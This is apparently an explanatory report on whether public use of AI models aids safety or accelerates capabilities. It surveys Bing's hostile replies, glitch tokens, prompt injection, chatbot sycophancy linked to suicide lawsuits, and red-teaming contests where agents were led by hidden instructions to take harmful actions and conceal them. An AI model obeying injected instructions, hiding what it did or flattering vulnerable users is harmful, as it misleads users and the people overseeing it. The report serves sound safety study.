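# Does public use of AI models help safety or speed up capabilities?

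## What does the question mean, and who counts as the public?

Public use of AI models is the use of advanced artificial intelligence by people outside the companies that build it. It began on a small scale in 2020 and became widespread after November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, online for free. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether this was good. Some think that a large public finds failures a company's own staff would miss, and that people who have tried the technology take its risks more seriously. Others think that users mainly give developers ideas, data, money and a reason to race one another, so stronger models arrive sooner and there is less time to make them safe.

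Both sides can be right, because a single conversation can help safety a little and speed up capabilities a little. People also disagree partly because "public use" is a broad phrase. It covers a student who wants help with an essay and a hobbyist trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and people often stretch it to include the company's decision to give the public access.

### From a waiting list to a billion users

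The public was small at first. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened an interface to GPT-3, its text-writing model, to selected companies and researchers who had applied for access. By September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). This was a restricted release, in which the developer picks the users, rather than a general release, which admits anyone who signs up. OpenAI had moved to a general release, at least in the countries it supported, by March 2022, when its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported the end of the waiting list. ChatGPT followed eight months later, and OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free preview for gathering feedback and learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

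The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February, put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. By September, OpenAI alone had over one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, according to Friar (2026) in *The Work Now Within Reach*. Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer products, has said it has 1.2 billion active users, after gaining 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Both figures come from OpenAI and cover only its own products, so the total number of people using AI is presumably larger.

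Today's users also differ from the people who joined the waitlist for GPT-3. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that the fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. This somewhat affects what users can find out, because models tend to perform worse in languages that make up less of their training data.

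### What happens when someone types a question

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. Training uses enormous amounts of text to make small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until likely words such as "right" or "around" get the highest probabilities. Since several words would fit, the choice is partly random, and the same question can produce different answers. A user who sees a model make a bad error may therefore be unable to reproduce it.

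The text a user submits to a model is called the prompt. GPT-3 continued whatever pattern the prompt contained, so a user could give it a new task without changing the model, by typing a few worked examples and leaving the last one unfinished.

Training is a separate and far more expensive process. In pre-training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to give a model its broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by having people compare several answers and then adjusting it towards the ones they preferred. Customers use the model only after this training. Their use is called inference, in which the finished model produces an output from an input without changing its weights. A chatbot may appear to learn during a conversation because the software includes the earlier messages in each new prompt.

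A conversation changes a model only if the developer later trains on it, which depends on company policy and the user's settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but it excludes business customers' data by default. Users could easily overlook that pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can make the whole conversation available for training even if they have opted out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its own choice about training in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It keeps chats for up to five years if users agree to training and for 30 days if they do not. Both companies tell users that the data will improve safety and general skills, which for Anthropic include coding and reasoning.

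Any claim about ChatGPT's launch has to account for the delay between use and training. The underlying model came from a series that had finished its main training in early 2022, and OpenAI's own trainers wrote and ranked the sample conversations that turned it into a chatbot. The people who tried it that November could therefore have made only later models more capable.

### Three ways to reach a model

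Most people use a model through a chat product, which combines the model with a web page or app, content filters and often a search tool. The developer runs all of it, can keep the conversations, and can change the product quickly. Programmers more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send prompts to the developer's computers and receive the answers. The developer can still watch for abuse and cut off a customer. With downloadable weights, users copy the model and run it on their own machines. They can then remove safeguards more easily, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer sees conversations only if someone chooses to send them.

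Public access is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension along the whole range between concentrating power and containing risk. OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for choosing an API over downloadable weights: it would bring in money for research, smaller firms could not afford to run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse. The first and last reasons pull in opposite directions on this report's question, since an API lets a developer see and stop misuse but also charge for every request.

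### Four things people do with one

Ordinary use means using a model to get something done, without trying to test it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in four countries, found that personal matters accounted for 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, 62% in India and 64% in Brazil. The rest were about work and coursework. Writing was the largest category of work use in all four countries. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in the Indian sample, well below a global estimate of 27%, probably because the sample was young and included many students.

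Probing is using a model to find out what it does, where it fails and why. It requires no credentials and can look just like ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot the same riddle in ten wordings may be bored or may be running an experiment. A study that sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal life would presumably count most amateur probing as personal, so we can't tell from the figures above how common it is.

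Public red-teaming is organised testing in which a company, government or conference invites outsiders to make a model misbehave and records what they find. OpenAI ran a smaller, related effort from ChatGPT's launch, a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. The company was interested in new risks, but also in harmful answers that might come up when nobody was attacking the system, which ordinary users are well placed to notice.

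The fourth activity is building tools on top of a model. Quizlet, which makes study aids, and the discussion site Reddit were among the first to do this with GPT-3. Builders learn a lot about where a model fails, because its failures affect their products. They also write software that lets a model plan, remember and act, which may get more out of the model than its developer did.

### Capabilities, alignment and safety understanding

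Capabilities are what a model can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email has that capability even if it declines every request for one. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and the study of how to do so. A model can be very capable and badly aligned, or the reverse.

In this report, safety understanding means reliable knowledge of how and why models fail or cause harm, in a form that others can check and use. A screenshot of a chatbot giving an alarming answer does not meet this standard, but a record of the model, the prompt, and how often the model repeats the answer comes much closer.

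Alignment and capabilities are easier to separate in theory than in a commercial product. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training to follow users' intentions, as alignment research, and its customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. In a statement of its plans for AI that surpasses human intelligence, OpenAI called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, though it added that safety should advance faster relative to capabilities than it had been. OpenAI sells models, so it has an obvious interest in the first claim. Still, InstructGPT is a real example of the overlap, so some effects of public use count as both helping safety and speeding up capabilities.

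### Two chains of effect

The claims about public use come down to two sequences of cause and effect:

- **Safety:** people use a model; they find failures, leave records that researchers can study, and become aware of the risks; developers and governments respond; less harm follows.
- **Capabilities:** people use a model; they find techniques that get more out of it, supply training data, and attract money and rival companies; developers build stronger models sooner.

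Each chain can stop at any step. For example, a failure that a user finds but never reports adds nothing to safety understanding, and a fee that only covers the cost of running the chatbot doesn't fund research.

Some evidence supports the early links. In its 2022 account of lessons from the API, OpenAI said it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of the texts GPT-3 could write because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial with longer texts showed that the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules. A laboratory probably could not have learned this without customers, although a few hundred might have been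 enough.

As for awareness of risk, OpenAI has argued that gradual release lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI while the stakes are still fairly low. This is part of its case for iterative deployment, which means releasing progressively stronger models so that developers and society can learn from each one.

On the capabilities side, Friar writes that revenue from growing use pays for the company's next generation of research and infrastructure. In the statement that defends gradual release, the company also names "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible harm of deployment that could lead it to change course. An admission against the company's own interest probably deserves more weight than its account of the benefits.

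### One user, one release, and what would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a user called Mira discovers on Monday that a chatbot will explain how to forge a prescription if the request is in verse. She reports it, and the developer fixes the fault the next day. How much her report achieved depends on what other users would have done. If someone else would have reported the same trick on Thursday, she brought the repair forward by only three days, but she achieved much more if nobody else would have thought of it for a year. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same reasoning to danger when it defines the "marginal risk" of a model as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

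Any one user's discoveries therefore matter less as the number of users grows, because someone else is more likely to make them anyway. Payments, unlike discoveries, add up instead of duplicating one another, but one person's share is tiny. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in $1 billion a year by August 2026. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that is at most about a dollar per user per year. The amount varies widely between users, because subscribers pay far more and the advertisements run in only about 40 countries. Once OpenAI has paid for the computing, many users of the free version may well leave it with less money for research.

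A company's release of a model is a much larger action than one person's decision to use it. A release brings in all the users at once, along with their discoveries, data and payments, and it can show competitors that a market exists, which no single customer does. The effect of one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the other. Even if ChatGPT's launch sped up AI development by a year, a person who signs up today does not speed it up noticeably. The launch could also have been harmful even if adding one more account is harmless.

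The counterfactual for a release is harder to determine than Mira's. A rival might have launched something similar a few months later, in which case the release mostly brought public use forward by those few months. Before ChatGPT, the public already had access to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which were open to anyone in a supported country who signed up for the API, and the model behind the chatbot had existed for most of a year. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made access cheaper and more convenient, and the number of users grew very soon afterward.

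## What have users discovered about how models fail?

An odd answer from a chatbot becomes useful knowledge in stages. Someone notices it, other people reproduce it, researchers work out the cause, and the developer changes something. Most odd answers presumably never get past the first stage, because the user rephrases the question and moves on. A few have gone much further, and they differ in which stage they reached and in how much they depended on many members of the public using the model.

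### Bing's hostile conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing and began admitting people from a waiting list. Within about a week, users were posting conversations in which its replies became argumentative or threatening. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, collected some of the strangest in *Bing* (2023). The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist. According to Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023), the chatbot's replies to Roose gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, and declared love for him.

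Within days, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* linked the behaviour to conversations of 15 or more questions. The company believed that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the tone of the user's messages. Both ideas are plausible, because each new prompt contains the earlier messages, and a long argument is likely to be continued with more arguing. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, added on Twitter that a run of rude messages could make the model confuse its own messages with the user's, so that it predicted the user's next line instead of answering.

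To address the problem, Microsoft limited chats to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. This made little difference to most people, since by Microsoft's count the vast majority found what they wanted within 5 exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft soon relaxed the limits, and by 8 March it was moving to 10 exchanges per conversation and 120 per day (Digital Trends, 2023).

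Such limits keep users away from the conditions that produce hostile replies, but they don't change the model's tendency to continue a quarrel. A year later, Fortune (2024) described similar replies from Copilot, Microsoft's newer chatbot. A user who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder had asked it to avoid emojis, but it kept using them and then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." Outsiders had no access to the model, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was the same.

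Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* similarly claimed that the company had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months of laboratory work. Taken alone, these claims would make Bing a very good argument for public use, but they are incomplete.

However, a user had reported the problem more than two months before the launch. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Semafor found that another tester had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and that the customer service representative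 on the forum seemed not to know what was going on. Parakhin at first insisted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI also warned Microsoft early in 2023 not to launch without further training. Accounts differ on which model the Indian testers used. Microsoft said the tests were based on "earlier models". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) relays a New Yorker investigation which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Indian Bing users in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Gupta may therefore have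 been using something close to the model Roose used, though none of these accounts establishes that.

A restricted test and one annoyed user were enough to reveal the failure without a worldwide launch. The launch added pressure to fix it. The complaints of November 2022 led to no visible change, whereas Microsoft capped conversations within about ten days of the hostile replies becoming news. Publicity helped, but a company that read its own support forum could have had most of that benefit earlier and with less trouble.

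### The tokens that models could not repeat

A few weeks before the Bing launch, two researchers came across a much stranger failure while working on something else. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens. Each token also has an embedding, a long row of numbers. Training adjusts these embeddings so that those of tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together.

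Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had been sorting these embeddings into groups while taking part in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how the same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing near the centres of groups they had nothing to do with. The pair found no explanation through web searches, so they tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute".

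Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve versions of the request and moved to a GPT-3 model on OpenAI's API, where they could set the "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the same prompt should always produce the same answer. They ran all 50,257 tokens through the model and used automatic matching to clear all but a few thousand. A second round with ChatGPT left 374. Of these, 241 were fragments that the models tended to complete, such as "ysics", which became "physics". The researchers called the other 133 truly weird. GPT-3 responded to them with evasions, insults, unrelated words or sentences such as "You are not authorized to access this information."

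In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) tested whether models simply struggle with unfamiliar strings. They showed three models a few examples of text being repeated, then gave them a new string to repeat. Two of the models were versions of GPT-2, and the third was GPT-J, an independently built model with the same basic token list.

| Model | Repeated 85 strange tokens | Repeated 100 English words | Repeated 100 nonsense strings |
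|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models handled nonsense about as well as English. A tokenizer breaks a nonsense string into small, common pieces that appear often in the training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space before it) is a single token, and the researchers suspected that it had hardly ever appeared there. OpenAI had built the token list from one collection of web text and trained the models on another, more carefully filtered one. Readers of the original post traced several of the names to Reddit users who had spent years counting upwards together, one number per comment. Their usernames had appeared often enough to become tokens, but the filtering presumably removed the comments themselves because they were so dull.

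Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a partial explanation. Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, tested it properly in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, although in some cases it also routinely shrinks all the embeddings. Tokens that rarely appear should therefore keep unusually small embeddings. Land and Bartolo used this and related signs to rank each model's tokens by how little training they seemed to have had, then prompted the model with the top 2%. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance of coming next, even after a prompt that made repeating it the obvious continuation.

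One of their models, OLMo, has public training data, so they could count how often each token appeared in it. The signs closely matched these counts, from tokens that almost never appeared to the most common ones. Checking only the top 2% of the list caught 175 of the 191 bad tokens found by a full search.

A comparison between two other results is, to my mind at least as persuasive as the correlation.

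GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same data used to build its tokenizer, and only 10 of its 993 candidate tokens were confirmed as broken. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 178 confirmed broken tokens. The two models have nearly the same token list, but the one whose training data differed from its tokenizer's data had far more broken tokens.

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, although an older GPT-3 model still misbehaved. Google's Gemma team fixed a related tokenizer fault after Land and Bartolo reported it, and anyone who builds a model can now scan for such tokens with the tool they published. This failure went through every stage, but it mattered less than most because few people would type a neglected token by accident. Such tokens still waste space in the token list and can break software that depends on a model, and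 Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use them to get around safeguards.

Rumbelow and Watkins described the failure as previously undocumented, but at least a few enthusiasts already knew of the token. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter discussion of 2 February, one participant had been using models' different answers to work out which OpenAI models were related. The researchers turned this curiosity into a finding by using access that most users never have: downloadable weights for GPT-2 and GPT-J, an API with a temperature setting, and later a model with open training data. ChatGPT supplied an early clue, but they found it unsuitable for the main tests because it lacked those controls and kept changing. A few hundred well-equipped researchers could have made this discovery without mass public use.

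### Text that a model mistakes for instructions

In September 2022, people building software on GPT-3 drew public attention to a weakness that has proved important. A program might combine the developer's instruction, such as "translate this into French", with an email from a stranger. If the email contains a command, the model may follow the command instead of translating it. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison recalls naming the problem "prompt injection" on 12 September.

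The early stages took almost no time. Anyone with an API account could reproduce the effect, and the cause was in the basic design. The model receives the instruction and the email as one stream of text and relies only on learned habits to tell which part to obey. OpenAI's engineers could have deduced this before any user did, and some of them may have.

The last stage, fixing the problem, is incomplete. A developer can train a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, and can filter suspicious text, but both measures only make the model less likely to mistake those commands for its instructions. The possible harm has also grown. In 2022 the usual result was a spoiled translation, but a model that reads web pages and can send messages or change files may act on a stranger's instructions. Land and Bartolo cite the spread of such systems as a reason to care more about malicious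 input.

Publicity was useful here even without a fix. The many programmers who decide what a model may read and do are best able to limit the damage, and a private report to OpenAI would not have reached them.

### Chatbots that agree too readily

In 2025 and 2026 people reported a slower kind of failure, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. For example, a user becomes convinced that strangers are sending him coded messages, and the chatbot agrees and helps him find more. Researchers call the general tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". They had already described it by April 2023, when Willison first learned of it from a paper on language models. Developers therefore had reason to expect some of this, though perhaps not how badly it could end for a vulnerable person.

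In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini connects sycophancy with the related harm of models encouraging suicide. He describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide, in which they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In messages the parents cite, the boy wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. Seven more lawsuits making similar allegations followed in November 2025. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, said that its model behaved safely in almost all such conversations, and described planned improvements. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o.

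A lawsuit presents messages chosen by one side. Carlini works for a competitor of OpenAI, though he says he also stands to gain if language models in general succeed. Even with these caveats, the quoted replies are alarming.

This failure was often noticed by people other than the user. Someone whose false belief a chatbot has just confirmed is likely to feel satisfied and might even press the thumbs-up button, so ordinary feedback is a poor way to detect failures that please users. Relatives, journalists and lawyers discover the problem later by reading the conversation, sometimes after irreversible harm.

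It is also hard to tell from such cases how common dangerous conversations are. If a billion people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot, and one in a million of those conversations went dangerously wrong, that would be about a thousand a week, yet a test of ten thousand conversations would probably find none. OpenAI's statement about "almost all" conversations and the parents' account can both be true. Only the developer has enough conversations to estimate the rate, and its estimate depends on how it defines a dangerous reply and how well its software detects one. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much the chatbot contributed to the harm, since people who are already unwell use chatbots too. Measuring that contribution requires a comparison, for example between similar users of more and less sycophantic versions.

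### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

People share conversations because they are striking, so ordinary correct answers rarely get collected. Willison reports that his collection of Bing's weirdest replies drew over a million visitors. By Microsoft's figures, 71% of ratings for Bing's AI answers that same week were positive. Readers could learn from the collection that Bing sometimes gave hostile replies, but not how often.

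Screenshots are also easy to fake. Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's were authentic, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus at first thought the exchange was a hoax.

Even an honest report may be impossible to check a month later. Rumbelow and Watkins found that ChatGPT at first repeated the token "Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it returned "406", and later still it stopped after an opening quotation mark. The GPT-3 model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The researchers guessed that tiny rounding errors determined which of several almost equally likely answers the model gave.

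Users can easily go wrong by accepting a model's description of itself. Roose's chatbot called itself Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed that this was a real codename. Its talk of escape was less informative. A name can appear in a model's instructions or training data, but a model would also produce a sentence about longing to be free when continuing a conversation that resembles science fiction. The strange tokens are a clearer example. A shortage of training text led to the response "You are not authorized to access this information," which a user could easily have taken as evidence of a hidden security rule.

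### What repetition by many people adds

Defenders of public use can reply that the number of conversations makes up for some of this. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, a laboratory that runs 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while users who have a million between them will almost certainly see it, about ten times on average.

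Users also write to models in ways that a laboratory's tests may not cover. OpenAI found that the academic test sets available in 2022 often did not reflect the risks it met in practice, partly because their prompts were written in a different style from real ones. If a laboratory's automated conversations all resemble what its staff would type, even a million of them may miss what a bored or angry customer would do in the fifteenth message.

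However, users who see a failure may not report it. If only one in a hundred affected users tells anyone, those ten occurrences have only about a 10% chance of producing a report. Even then, the developer may overlook the report, as Gupta's post shows.

Repeated reports are most convincing when the people making them have not influenced one another. After Roose's article, thousands of users presumably tried to provoke Bing in the same way, so their results show that the behaviour was reproducible but are weak evidence of how Bing behaved with everyone else. Gupta's post is stronger evidence because it came from a different country in November 2022, before the publicity, and closely resembled the later conversations. The timing also makes a hoax seem unlikely.

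Having many users helps much less with explaining failures than with finding them. A million people could have asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and received "distribute" without anyone learning why. Finding the cause took two researchers with access to the embeddings, and then two more who could compare a model with its training data.

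## What do organised public tests and chat records add?

Most people who come across a failure don't report it, and those who do usually share only a screenshot. Organised tests avoid both problems by rewarding people for finding faults and keeping every conversation, including those in which the model behaved well. Chat records can provide similar evidence about ordinary use.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

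In 2022 Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to try to make a chatbot behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks they made. At every turn, the participant saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a separate model that scores how harmless a reply is.

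Participants attacked four types of chatbot without knowing which type they had. The first was a plain language model given one example conversation to imitate. The second was given fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third used "rejection sampling": it wrote sixteen replies and showed only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to produce replies that scored well. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights).

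In the scoring model's ratings, larger reinforcement-learning chatbots were harder to attack, while size made little difference to the other three types. The rejection-sampling chatbots were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because they avoided answering questions. The result about size is less convincing because Anthropic had trained the reinforcement-learning chatbots to do well on this kind of score, and participants' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

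A less prominent but probably more useful result is that the chatbot with fourteen good examples was no harder to attack than the plain one. This safeguard had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed lists of prompts. Unlike a fixed list, people can change their approach when something fails.

The study also showed that it is hard to agree on what counts as harm. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how far the attacker had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale, with the attacker's own rating included, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Any success rate from this study therefore depends a good deal on who judged the conversations.

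The crowd also missed some types of attack. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them saved time by putting new words into the same template. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, even though the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data.

Anthropic published the attacks for other researchers, and it had already used some of them to train the safer chatbots. This is one of the few cases that show the whole safety process, from a person finding a bad reply to a model giving fewer of them. But the attackers were paid workers with access to unreleased models, so the study provides little evidence about whether a general release is necessary.

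### Two thousand people at a hacker convention

Members of the public tested AI models in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 testers and lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the developers whose models they tried. The White House backed the event, and 220 students from 18 states attended.

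Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions over two and a half days. The judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or about 42%.

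Success varied widely by topic. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics and 61% for false geography, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. These percentages overstate how often the chatbots failed, because people submitted only their best attempts. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations, and the people in those conversations were trying to cause failures.

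One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a mistake, which an ordinary user might do by accident, worked much better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot replied with details of the country's large ore reserves. The organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that people who mention their preferences or personal details may unintentionally lead a model to the answer they want. This is close to the sycophancy that later appeared in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

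The organisers published their analysis in 2024 and released the conversations to researchers, but without identifying the developer of each model. The systems also weren't equivalent, since some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others models with extra layers of filtering. Researchers can learn from the data that chatbots in 2023 often accepted false premises, but not which company's safeguards worked or why.

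The next year's event required better evidence. One of the winners wrote in a post for CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, that it was less flashy and moved away from one-off prompts. The winner explained that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is supposed to do. Reporting such a flaw means making a claim about how the model generally behaves, which other people can test.

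### Contests for prize money

By 2025 the largest contests tested agents, which are models that can use software tools, for example to send email or buy goods. Many took place on a website run by Gray Swan, a security company that also tests unreleased models for their developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest held in March and April of that year, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules they had been given, in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain many attempts. Neither rate measures the risk to an ordinary user. For someone building a product, it probably matters more that every model broke its rules at least once for every kind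 of violation the organisers tested.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some from outside the contest. Most models failed on nearly all the targeted violations within 10 to 100 tries at each. Attacks that had worked on one company's model often worked on another's, so switching supplier may not protect a customer. The organisers planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers could not simply tune their models to resist known attacks.

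Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest in which participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no clue that it had. In most scenarios, a program could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, which removed much of the disagreement that had troubled Anthropic's reviewers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

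The gap between those two models is informative because both faced the same contest, although participants could spend more effort on some models than others. The overall rate of about 3% is harder to interpret. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas and that a longer contest would have found more successful attacks.

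Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received all the results. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. It's hard to tell how much safer the models became, because developers don't usually publish which reports led to which fixes.

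### Do crowds find what experts and programs miss?

Organised public tests clearly find attacks that a fixed list of known attacks misses. In a contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), more than 500 participants got past the defences in every scenario, while the fixed list got past none. But developers can also use programs that write an attack, look at the reply and try again, so these programs are a better comparison for a human crowd than a fixed list is.

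Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles on a website. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, while those who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%. On some puzzles that needed an inventive idea, though, successful manual attempts were about five times faster than automated ones.

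The comparison between humans and machines is not a fair one because users chose their own approach, and someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably already knows more about chatbots. The researchers also had to guess who was using automation. One of their rules classed any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the "automated" group may include more persistent people working by hand. A person also decided what each program should try. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that owns the website.

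Other work suggests that human and automated testing each find attacks the other misses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods discover effective but unnatural inputs that people rarely think of, while people invent some strategies that automated systems don't. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, cite a 2024 study in which human testers were much better than the programs of the time at attacks spread over several messages. Developers have since built programs to carry out such attacks, so this advantage may not have lasted.

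By the end of 2025 OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent in its web browser, Atlas. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that this model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In response, OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company chose which discoveries to describe, and it didn't say how many of the human testers' finds the model had missed.

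None of these studies compares a large untrained crowd, a small expert team and a program on the same task with the same time and budget, so it's unclear how much the size of a crowd matters. Judging by the contests, it may matter mainly because a larger crowd brings in unusual individuals. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the 2026 results, much as a small minority wrote most of Anthropic's attacks. Contests can also attract people whom a company hiring security experts would probably not interview, such as the Melbourne lawyer who was the best performer on Gray Swan's original site (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

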